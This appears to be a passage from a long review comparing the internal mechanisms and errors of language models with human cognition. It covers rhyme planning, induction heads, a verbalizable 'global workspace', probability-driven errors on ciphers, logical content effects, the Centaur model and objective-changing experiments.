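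In a rival account, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as responding when the answer lies in a certain range or leaves a certain remainder. The model produces the correct answer because that answer fits the most rules. The two accounts partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds to sums with a remainder of 4 after division by 10 could be seen as a separate rule or as one piece of a circle. They differ more on whether the pieces make up one general procedure, and Goodfire's finding that several tasks share the pieces is evidence that they do.

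None of these accounts matches either of the human methods described earlier for 47 + 38 (adding in columns, or rounding and correcting). Like people who learned arithmetic at school, Haiku does use a memorised table of single-digit sums. People can also estimate an answer and check its last digit, but these studies didn't test whether anyone combines the two the way Haiku does.

Even a wrong answer could come from either method. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85. If Haiku's estimate were 89 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would also be 85. To tell the methods apart, researchers would need to see which sums produce the error. Forgetting to carry should cause errors only in sums that require a carry, while a poor estimate could also make the answer ten too high in a sum without one.

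### Planning a rhyme

A language model that writes one token at a time can represent possible rhymes before it starts a line. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line.

These features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features promoted comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same change at any other token had no effect, so the plan seems to form at the line break.

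Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different method and found the same kind of planning in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model planned to rhyme "night" with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced the planned word with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so changing the plan also changed the word before the rhyme.

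Next-token prediction can reward planning ahead. A human poet chooses some of a line's words to prepare for its rhyme, so a model that represents the likely rhyme early can predict those words better. It is less clear how often models plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always plan or because their method missed the features.

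In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning varies with model size, using Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first choose "an" rather than "a". The larger models were better at this kind of planning. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

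Of the four mechanisms, planning is the easiest to recognise from human experience, since someone writing a couplet may also pick the last word first and then write towards it. The similarity is in the order of the steps. Nobody has compared how many rhymes a person and a model consider, how they choose among them or when they abandon one, and poets probably differ in how they work.

### Copying and episodic recall

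If a text mentions an unusual name such as "Zarko Bellin" and later repeats "Zarko", a good language model should predict "Bellin" next, even if the name wasn't in its training data. Transformers do this with attention heads in two different layers. Attention heads are components that let one position in the text draw information from earlier positions. Researchers at Anthropic described the mechanism in 2021 and 2022.

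1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's representation a record of the token before it. The position of "Bellin" now carries the information that "Zarko" came just before.
2. When "Zarko" appears again, a head in a later layer looks for a position that carries this information. It finds "Bellin" and raises the probability of that token.

The second head, called an induction head, also works on random sequences of tokens, so it can't depend on phrases memorised from the training data. Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models suddenly become much better at using earlier text. In small models, removing the heads at test time greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

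Copying lowers the loss because texts often repeat themselves, but how a model copies depends on its architecture. A single-layer Transformer can't form this two-step copying circuit. An older recurrent network would have to keep the name in its fixed-size memory until it was needed.

Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, proposed that induction heads have a counterpart in human memory. When people recall a list of words in any order, they tend to follow one word with a neighbour from the list, more often the next word than the previous one. In a standard theory of memory, recalling a word also brings back the context in which the person learned it, and that context cues the neighbouring words. Ji-An and colleagues found induction heads that behave similarly. When a token repeats, these heads attend most to the tokens near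 its earlier occurrence, with a preference for those that came after it. Removing the heads that best fitted the memory theory reduced the models' ability to learn from context.

This parallel is closer than a match in outputs alone because it involves a detailed retrieval pattern and a known circuit. It supports a shared principle of retrieval, in which an item leads back to its earlier context and then to what came next. The parallel doesn't extend to memory storage, since a Transformer's record of a text doesn't fade as a reader's memory does.

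### Breaking lines

Predicting text with a fixed line width requires working out whether the next word will fit on the line. This is hard for a model because it receives tokens, not characters or an image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), an Anthropic study led by Wes Gurnee, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves the problem. Scott Alexander used this study as an example.

Haiku keeps a running count of the characters in the current line and represents it as a position along a curve that bends through a few dimensions. The curve makes neighbouring counts easier to tell apart than a straight line would, and it uses less of the network's capacity than a separate dimension for every count. Another curve represents the width of the line, which the model infers from earlier line breaks.

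Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other when the count is a set distance short of the width. Several heads do this for different distances, and together they measure the remaining space fairly precisely. The model then compares that space with the length of the predicted next word. If the line is 50 characters wide, the count is 44 and the next word needs nine characters, the model predicts a line break. When the researchers overwrote the count, the predicted line breaks changed accordingly.

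Each feature that represents the count is most active over one stretch of the line, much as each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is most active in a particular location. The features also become less precise at higher counts, as human estimates of number do. These similarities are in how a quantity is represented, and they may arise because brains and the model both have to represent many values with limited resources. The task itself has no close human counterpart, since a person writing by hand can see the edge of the page and rarely counts letters.

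### A workspace inside the model

A person can walk without thinking about each step but can also pay attention to a step and describe it. Global workspace theory explains this difference by proposing that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. In their workspace paper, Gurnee and colleagues test whether language models have something similar. They address only how a model uses information and take no position on whether models have experiences.

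People can usually report what they are conscious of, so the researchers began by looking for internal states that a model could put into words. They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. Let h_ℓ be the model's activation at layer ℓ for one token. The researchers calculated how a small change in h_ℓ would affect the last layer at that token and at every later one, and averaged the result over many positions in 1,000 texts:

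J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual final step, W_U, which turns the last layer into a score for each token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from effects specific to one text. The simpler readout that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used assumes that all layers encode information in the same way, and it works poorly in early layers.

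Each word in the vocabulary has a direction in the network's activations, and usually no more than about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the states made up of such small combinations the J-space. They tested, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the J-space has five properties of human conscious access. In most of the tests, they swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

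| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of a sport, and the researchers swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It names rugby |
| Deliberate control | The model copies an unrelated sentence while working out 3² − 2 | The lens shows "nine", then "seven" in later layers |
| Reasoning | The model gives the number of legs of the animal that spins webs, and the researchers swap "spider" for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
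| Flexible use | The researchers swap "France" for "China" in questions about its capital, language and continent | The model answers each question for China |
| Selectivity | The researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | It calls the language French but continues the passage in Spanish |

In 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the tests of flexible use, it worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model's working representation of a small number doesn't match the word for it.

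The J-space is expected to support verbal report because the lens selects for that, but its role in silent reasoning doesn't follow from the definition. To test this role, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held only about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger part outside changed the answer in 28% of cases, which fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

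In the line-breaking task, Sonnet 4.5 used character counts automatically to break lines and flexibly to answer a question about them. While it continued a passage with a fixed line width, no character counts appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count appeared in the J-space and the model answered 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65.

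### What suppressing the workspace impaired

The researchers also suppressed most of the J-space's contents at once. At every token, they removed the ten most active word directions across a band of middle layers, except those for words the model was about to write. The model remained fluent, and most of its next-token predictions on ordinary text changed little.

Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judgements of sentiment and grammar, and finding an answer in a given passage. Its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell nearly to zero. It also became much worse at analogies, translation, summaries, simple ciphers and writing sonnets, and did worse on these tasks than an intact Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, it did much better when it could write out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold the intermediate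 results instead, as paper does for a person.

These results don't divide tasks into automatic and deliberate exactly as people would. Many people would call some multiple-choice questions deliberate work and translation into a familiar language almost automatic. The researchers allow for this by treating independence from the J-space as one possible definition of "automatic" for a model. The match with human automatic processing therefore depends partly on that definition, though their clearest examples, such as continuing a Spanish passage, do not.

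Most of these experiments used post-trained models, but Gurnee and colleagues also compared one with its base model. They found the J-space in both and concluded that next-token prediction alone is enough to produce it. Post-training changed what the J-space contained. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the post-trained model's J-space held "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still processing the message. The base model's J-space held "pain", "now" and "feels" at the same point.

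This is some of the best evidence so far that prediction can lead to a human-like organisation inside a model. But the model was a Transformer trained on human text, so prediction may not be the only cause. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when the J-space emerges during training or whether small models have one.

### How closely it matches the human workspace

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary invited by Anthropic, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark. They helped develop global workspace theory, and they see close parallels with it in the ability to report the workspace's contents, its limited capacity, the use of one representation by many processes, and the division between deliberate and automatic work. They find it especially interesting that the workspace emerged in training although nobody had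 designed it, and suggest that it may be a general solution for flexible thinking.

Haiku's false account of how it adds has also been compared to the way people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. In experiments on choice blindness, for instance, people fail to notice that a choice they are defending isn't the one they made. Both Haiku and people give false explanations, but the causes may differ, since Haiku could have learned its explanation from textbooks.

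The commentary went through several rounds while the Anthropic team was still running experiments, some of which answered its objections. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to be either fully conscious or not conscious at all. Neuroscientists call the sudden transition between the two ignition. Dehaene and Naccache at first found no evidence of ignition in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a blend of two country names. As the proportions of the blend changed, the activation changed gradually in early layers, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched abruptly from one country to the other.

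Capacity was another concern, because 25 active concepts would far exceed the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. With lists from one category, such as animals, it held dozens of related words, including some the model hadn't read yet. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space holds a few coherent ideas, each spread over many words, but they consider it unclear whether its limits match human ones.

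Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test from research on conscious control, in which a person has to avoid the response that comes most easily. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that implied France without naming it, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the workspace had little effect when the model was asked to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when asked for a different one. Those layers seem to help suppress an automatic answer, a function that Dehaene and Naccache attribute to the prefrontal cortex in people.

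Several differences remain. The brain sustains its workspace through loops between regions, which a Transformer lacks. A Transformer's layers can partly substitute for these loops. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. But the number of layers is fixed, while a person can hold a thought for as long as they like. Dehaene and Naccache add that the model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and that attention gives it equal access to everything earlier in the text. The human workspace also contains images, sounds and intended movements, while the J-space consists of words. This may be true of language models, or it may only appear so because the lens can detect only words.

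Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study consciousness and moral status in AI, are more cautious in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They accept that models have a privileged set of representations available for report and reasoning, but they aren't convinced that these form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. Perhaps one group of representations is available for arithmetic and another for creative writing, with little connection between them. The lens selects directions that strongly affect later words, so it would find both groups without distinguishing them.

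Butlin and colleagues also note that the classic theory describes separate specialised modules that the workspace connects. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown such modules in a model. Without them, it is less clear what broadcasting to the whole system would mean. A commentary in the same collection by Neel Nanda, who leads a group at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of language models, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access.

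Neuroscientists can't swap one thought for another in a person's brain and see what the person says next, an experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe as still a dream in their field. They have to infer the human workspace from reports, timing and brain recordings. Butlin and colleagues note that it is contested even whether the human mind consists of modules around a workspace. Global workspace theory is one leading theory of the human mind, and if it is wrong, the J-space may match the theory but resemble something that people don't have.

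## Errors and biases on tasks that people also do

Psychologists learn about the human mind from its mistakes, and the same approach works on language models, including those whose weights are secret. Some of the errors models make result from their training objective, and people would probably make them less often. Models also share some well-known human biases, though they may have copied these from human writing.

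### Deriving errors from the objective

Many tests of language models began as tests of people. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, warn that such tests tend to show what models and people have in common and to miss weaknesses that only models have. They suggest first working out what problem a system was shaped to solve, then using that to predict where it will fail. Biologists take the same approach with animals. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds.

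Language models are neural networks trained to predict the next word of internet text. From this, McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the right answer is probable text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less. These predictions apply even to tasks with only one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant.

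The prediction about answers comes from Bayes' rule. A model that picks the most probable output for a given input is picking the one that maximises

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right is how well the output explains the input, and the second is how common the output is as text. In a simple cipher, each coded message has exactly one solution, so an ideal decoder sets the first factor to zero for every other output, and the second factor makes no difference. A trained network's estimates are never that exact. Suppose the correct solution ends in "a bridge of their owl", but "a bridge of their own" is 10,000 times as common. If the model's first factor for "own" is a thousandth of that for "owl", the model still gives "own" ten times the probability of "owl". McCoy and colleagues' analysis is at Marr's computational level, and they don't claim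 that models calculate these factors separately.

### Ciphers, lists and counting

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". They used 100 sentences from a news site as the most probable answers. They made these less probable by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and less probable still by shuffling the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

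The table shows GPT-4's accuracy. Ku and colleagues give the figures for counting.

| Task | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | News sentence: 51% | Shuffled words: 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer is a probable sentence: 97% | Answer is improbable: 53% |
| Counting letters | Answer is 30: 97% | Answer is 29: 17% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | Probable input: 21% | Improbable input: 11% |
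| Forming an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

In a large collection of web text, alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between the two orders for words but hardly at all for numbers (last two rows).

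Ciphers with other shifts show that the rare tasks weren't simply harder. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with any other shift. Anyone who can move letters back by one place and by three can also move them back by two. The three successful shifts are the most common online, because a shift of 1 is the obvious example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. Rot-13 was by far the most common of the three in the text the researchers checked, yet GPT-4 decoded it least accurately. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have a different mix of documents.

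The effects of task frequency may come mainly from the training text rather than the objective, because any system that learns a task from examples will probably do worse when examples are scarce. The effect of answer probability is more closely related to next-token prediction, which trains a model to produce probable text. Even so, Bayes' rule would lead us to expect the same effect in people and any other system that combines imperfect evidence with prior expectations.

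### Models trained to reason

Both GPT models had some post-training, but McCoy and colleagues expected next-word prediction to matter more because it made up most of the training. OpenAI's o1 was a harder test of this view because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems through a long chain of written steps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of o1 on some of the same tasks. o1 did much better than the older models, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

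Task frequency still affected o1, and the effect showed up in its accuracy on harder versions of two tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. When the answer to a cipher was improbable, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Easier tasks could not reveal a difference in accuracy because the scores were too high. For example, o1 formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, though it used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second-letter acronyms.

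Reasoning in steps may not remove the effect, because a model generates each step as text and its output may be biased toward probable text there too. It might also be biased toward chains of reasoning that lead to plausible answers. McCoy and colleagues couldn't tell which of these applied to o1, since OpenAI shows users only the length of the reasoning and hasn't published its training details.

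There is less evidence about later reasoning models. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports a small check of one, DeepSeek-R1. R1 decoded a cipher correctly, but failed all five times to encode a phrase whose correct coded form was "udnler coptzh". Its intermediate steps were correct, but its final answers had one or two letters wrong or in the wrong order, such as "udnler copthz". These errors would be expected if improbable text is hard to produce, but the check included no probable answer for comparison. Nobody seems to have published the full comparison for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown whether the effect persists in the best of them.

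### Whether people are sensitive to probability

McCoy and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, but they suspect that people show most of these effects to a lesser degree. Some human errors look similar. When Gibson and colleagues gave people the sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter", many understood it to mean that the mother gave the candle to the daughter. McCoy and colleagues think people decoding a cipher would also tend to write "own" where the correct answer is "owl". However, they expect people to be better at following an abstract procedure. Someone who has decoded one message by counting back 13 letters can count back 12 just as well, whether or not the words form a sensible sentence.

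That seems right for a person with a pencil and plenty of time. A person in a hurry might decode a few letters and guess the rest, which would work much better for news sentences than for shuffled words. People and models may therefore differ only in how sensitive they are to the answer's probability. Failing with a shift of 2 while succeeding with 1 and 3 looks more like a sign that models use a different method, since a person who counts letters could manage all three. A fair experiment would give people and models the same messages and control how much working each could write down.

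### Believable conclusions

Probability also affects logical reasoning, and researchers have tested people and models on the same logic problems. People reason better when the content of a problem agrees with what they already believe, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, many people accept the argument "All students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays." They are much less likely to accept it when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although neither version is valid. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

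Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to people and five language models. In the easiest kind, the task was to decide what follows from a statement such as "puddles are bigger than seas". People and models both did well, and the content did not significantly affect accuracy. In the second kind, the task was to judge whether arguments like the one about students were valid. People and all five models did better when the argument was valid and its conclusion believable, or invalid and its conclusion unbelievable, mainly because they tended to accept believable conclusions whether or not they followed.

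The third kind was the Wason selection task, from the 1960s. A person sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and has to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Lampinen and colleagues found that realistic rules helped both people and models, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the models.

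Post-training doesn't seem to be responsible for these effects. The instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 2 did about as well as its base model and had similar content effects. Predicting human text was therefore enough to produce the bias, at least in a Transformer.

Models also tended to get the same individual problems right as people did, even among problems of the same type. They were more confident on problems that people answered faster, after the researchers controlled for problem type and whether the answers were correct. Both relationships are weak. The reported statistics correspond to a correlation of very roughly 0.25 between the accuracy of people and models on validity judgements, and about 0.1 on the easier problems. The correlations with response time are also about 0.1, and the Wason task showed no such relationship.

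In the published version of the Wason study, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) also emphasise that people did much worse than large models and made different errors. People often chose the two cards named in the rule (here D and 3), or both letters or both numbers. Models made these errors less often but were more likely to choose an irrelevant card such as F. Some of this difference may come from the method, since the models' errors looked more human when their answers were scored differently. People also clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds, while models had to output both choices at once.

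People and models also share errors in judging probabilities. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

People's probability estimates break this rule systematically, and Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's deviate from it in a similar pattern. When people or GPT-4 are asked about the same event repeatedly, their estimates also vary most for events of middling probability and least for events they consider very likely or very unlikely.

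### Copied errors and shared causes

A model could have copied such biases from its training text, which probably contains many bad arguments that people accepted because the conclusions were believable. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2024) conclude that models often mimic the human biases in their training data but sometimes overcome them. A model that overcomes a bias could still be copying, because the training text also includes logic textbooks.

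Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people and models might instead have developed the bias separately. Most situations people reason about are familiar, and most conclusions they meet are believable, so relying on prior knowledge helps people reach the right conclusion quickly and helps a model predict ordinary text. On this account, content effects and cipher errors have a common source, since in both cases an expectation affects a task that should depend only on form. But the content effect can't be just a preference for writing probable text, because in the validity task the believable conclusion was part of the question, the model only had to choose "valid" or "invalid", and the researchers corrected for how likely each answer was in general.

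Both explanations depend on human text, because a model learns from it which conclusions are believable. They differ on whether the model also learned the faulty inference from that text. Even if it copied the inference, its bias could still resemble the human one, since people may also pick up habits of reasoning from one another.

New problems, like those of Lampinen and colleagues, rule out the possibility that the model is recalling a published question and its usual wrong answer. That is a risk with the Wason task, which psychologists have written about for decades. The model could still be copying in a more general way, by applying a habit it learned from bad arguments to any content.

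Response times are harder to copy because people rarely write down how long an answer took. If a model is less confident on the problems that slow people down, the same thing may make those problems hard for both. But that could be something as simple as an unfamiliar word, and the correlations are weak. A model that had only copied people's answers to the Wason task would choose D and 3 as often as people do. The models make different errors, which is evidence against both simple copying and a fully shared mechanism.

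Ku and colleagues report another result that the copying account doesn't easily explain. Models asked to predict how people choose between gambles predicted much more rational choices than people make. If writing faithfully recorded people's irrational choices, a model trained to predict text might have predicted them better. Writing may not record them faithfully, in which case the errors that models share with people may have other causes. Post-training could also have made the models predict more rational choices.

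A more direct test would be to train one model on ordinary text and another on text with the same facts but no faulty arguments. If the second model still preferred believable conclusions, it couldn't have copied that preference from faulty arguments. Lampinen and colleagues proposed but didn't run experiments that change the training objective or data.

Researchers could also use methods for finding circuits to study the bias. If suppressing a model's representation of whether a conclusion is true made its judgements more logical, they would know how the bias operates, though not where it came from. They might find that a model copies people in one respect but not another. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described the school method of addition but added in a different way.

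### A model trained on human choices

Another way to get human-like errors is to train a model on them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101. This dataset contains more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments, all written out as text. The team left Llama's weights unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They computed the usual cross-entropy loss only on the tokens that recorded a person's choice.

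The team held back 10% of the participants for testing. They also tested on experiments that weren't in the training data, including one with a new cover story, one with an extra option and one on logical reasoning. The table gives the average loss per choice in natural-log units, where lower is better. Psychologists designed the cognitive models for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
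|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Extra option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a new participant made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted choices better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its uncertainty about a choice also predicted people's response times better than Llama's did.

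Binz and colleagues also had Centaur take part in experiments, continuing from its own earlier choices. In one, the two-step task, a player looks for treasure by choosing between two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but occasionally goes to the other's. If one of these rare trips leads to treasure, a player who simply repeats what was rewarded will take the same spaceship again, while one who considers the routes will take the other, because it usually flies to the planet where the treasure was. Some people mostly use the first strategy, some mostly use the second, and some mix the two. Centaur's simulated players varied in much the same way. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes this as a sign that Centaur reproduces the structure of people's suboptimal behaviour.

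*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found a weaker match between Centaur and people. On three tasks, Centaur predicted people's choices well, but the behaviour it generated on its own differed systematically from theirs. As with text, predicting is easier than generating, because a model that only predicts never has to continue from its own mistakes. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable. It describes the data such models generate as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but it too calls for continual checks against new human data.

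More seriously, critics found that Centaur's predictions remained accurate in some cases even when it had no information about the task, as Serre and Pavlick (2025) report in *From Prediction to Understanding*. Without that information, Centaur couldn't weigh the options as the participants did. It relied instead on regularities in the sequence of choices, a strategy that Serre and Pavlick call "fundamentally incompatible with human decision-making".

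Such a strategy can score well. For example, if a participant presses the left key nine times out of ten, a predictor can learn that frequency and give "left" a probability of 90% every time. Its average loss will be 0.33, lower than Centaur's overall average, even though it has no information about what the keys do or why the participant prefers the left one.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment by Pirolli and co-authors, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They note that Binz and colleagues originally presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, then softened the claim on publication. The published version describes a good predictor as only a first step towards a unified theory. Serre and Pavlick make a similar point using Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the movements of the planets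 accurately but was wrong about their causes.

Even if Centaur chose as people do, that would be weak evidence of what next-token prediction produces on its own, because Binz and colleagues trained it specifically to match human choices. They kept the same form of loss but replaced ordinary text with records of those choices. The results for Llama without fine-tuning are more relevant. It predicted new participants' choices nearly as well as the specialised cognitive models did, with a loss of 0.58 against 0.56. But Llama's input also included each participant's earlier choices, so it too may have picked up habits such as a preference for the left key. Testing it on first choices alone would better show how much it had learned about human decisions from text.

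## Experiments that change the objective or the training data

To separate the effects of objective, data, architecture and optimizer, researchers have to train networks that differ in only one of them. They can rarely afford to do this with large models, and changing the objective usually changes other things too. The few experiments of this kind are still better evidence about causes than any comparison of existing models.

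### Prediction and feedback in the same small network

In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught 102 adults an artificial language called Brocanto2 and trained small networks on it. The language has 13 words, which describe pieces and moves in a board game, and a simple grammar in which the verb follows its object and adjectives agree with their noun in gender. For seven days, the participants heard phrases and sentences, judged whether each was grammatical and then saw whether they were right. Nobody told them the rules. On the first day, they did this in an fMRI scanner.

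The models were two-layer Transformers with about 15 million parameters. One learned to predict the next token of grammatical sentences. Another learned to classify sentences as grammatical or not. It was given the correct answers in place of the feedback that people received. A third learned both tasks. At its best, the prediction model wrote new, grammatical sentences 91% of the time, and the classification model labeled every test sentence correctly. People's accuracy reached 79% on the last day.

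The researchers measured how much each pair of sentences differed in a model's activations and in people's brain activity, then checked whether the two sets of differences agreed. When they compared models with each other in the same way, the hidden layers of the prediction and feedback models had a correlation of only about 0.08, while copies of one model that started from different random weights correlated at 0.7 or more. The prediction model uniquely explained the largest share of brain activity, even though the people were learning from feedback.

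The models had the same architecture, but the prediction model was trained only on grammatical sentences. The result held when the researchers gave it as many sentences as the feedback model, though these too were all grammatical. The match may also have little to do with prediction in the brain. A predictor has to keep track of the words, as a listener does, whereas a classifier can discard everything about a sentence except whether it contains an error. Antonello and Huth give a similar explanation for the success of larger models, that prediction produces features useful for many purposes.

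Some of the results favour feedback. By the end of training, the feedback model matched people's judgements better than the prediction model did. Yang and colleagues also built a model of each participant to predict that person's score on new sentences on day seven. When these models used only the participants' early answers, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.27. Adding the brain activity that the feedback model had captured raised it to 0.43, while adding the activity that the prediction model had captured made no significant difference.

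Results from a network this small, trained on 13 words, are weak evidence about what prediction produces in a model trained on trillions. The participants also had prior knowledge of language, since they all spoke Mandarin and had studied English.

### From next-token prediction to masked diffusion

Researchers can get evidence from larger models by changing the objective of a network that has already been trained. A masked-diffusion model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides, and generates text by filling in blanks over several steps. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two such models, Dream and DiffuLLaMA, in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Other developers had made them by further training Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, two next-token models with 7 billion parameters each.

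They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the right answer on four tasks and compared the 1,000 most influential connections before and after the conversion. The counts in the table are calculated from the overlap scores they report. The layer number is an average weighted by influence.

| Task | Connections in common (Qwen, LLaMA) | Average layer, Qwen to Dream | Average layer, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA |
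|---|---|---|---|
| Saying who received something in a short story | 324, 162 | 17.5 to 20.4 | 18.2 to 19.8 |
| Completing a year so that it is later than another | 450, 102 | 18.7 to 14.4 | 17.3 to 11.7 |
| Combining given numbers to reach a target | 16, 62 | 16.5 to 4.8 | 17.1 to 5.3 |
| Filling in a phrase between two passages | 367, 35 | 13.7 to 3.8 | 13.1 to 3.9 |

A model can do the first two tasks from left to right, and on these the important connections stayed at a similar depth or moved to moderately earlier layers. The other two tasks depend on something further ahead, either a target that the whole calculation has to reach or the text after the gap, and on these the important connections moved into the first few layers. Dream also solved 48% of the number puzzles, compared with 24% for Qwen.

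Interventions support part of this account. In the story task, disabling the connections the two models shared cut accuracy to 28%, while disabling the same number of unshared ones left it at 92%. In the number puzzles, disabling the early-layer structures hurt performance more than disabling comparable parts elsewhere. The change in depth is more convincing than the overlap, because Qwen and Dream shared more connections for filling in phrases than for the story task.

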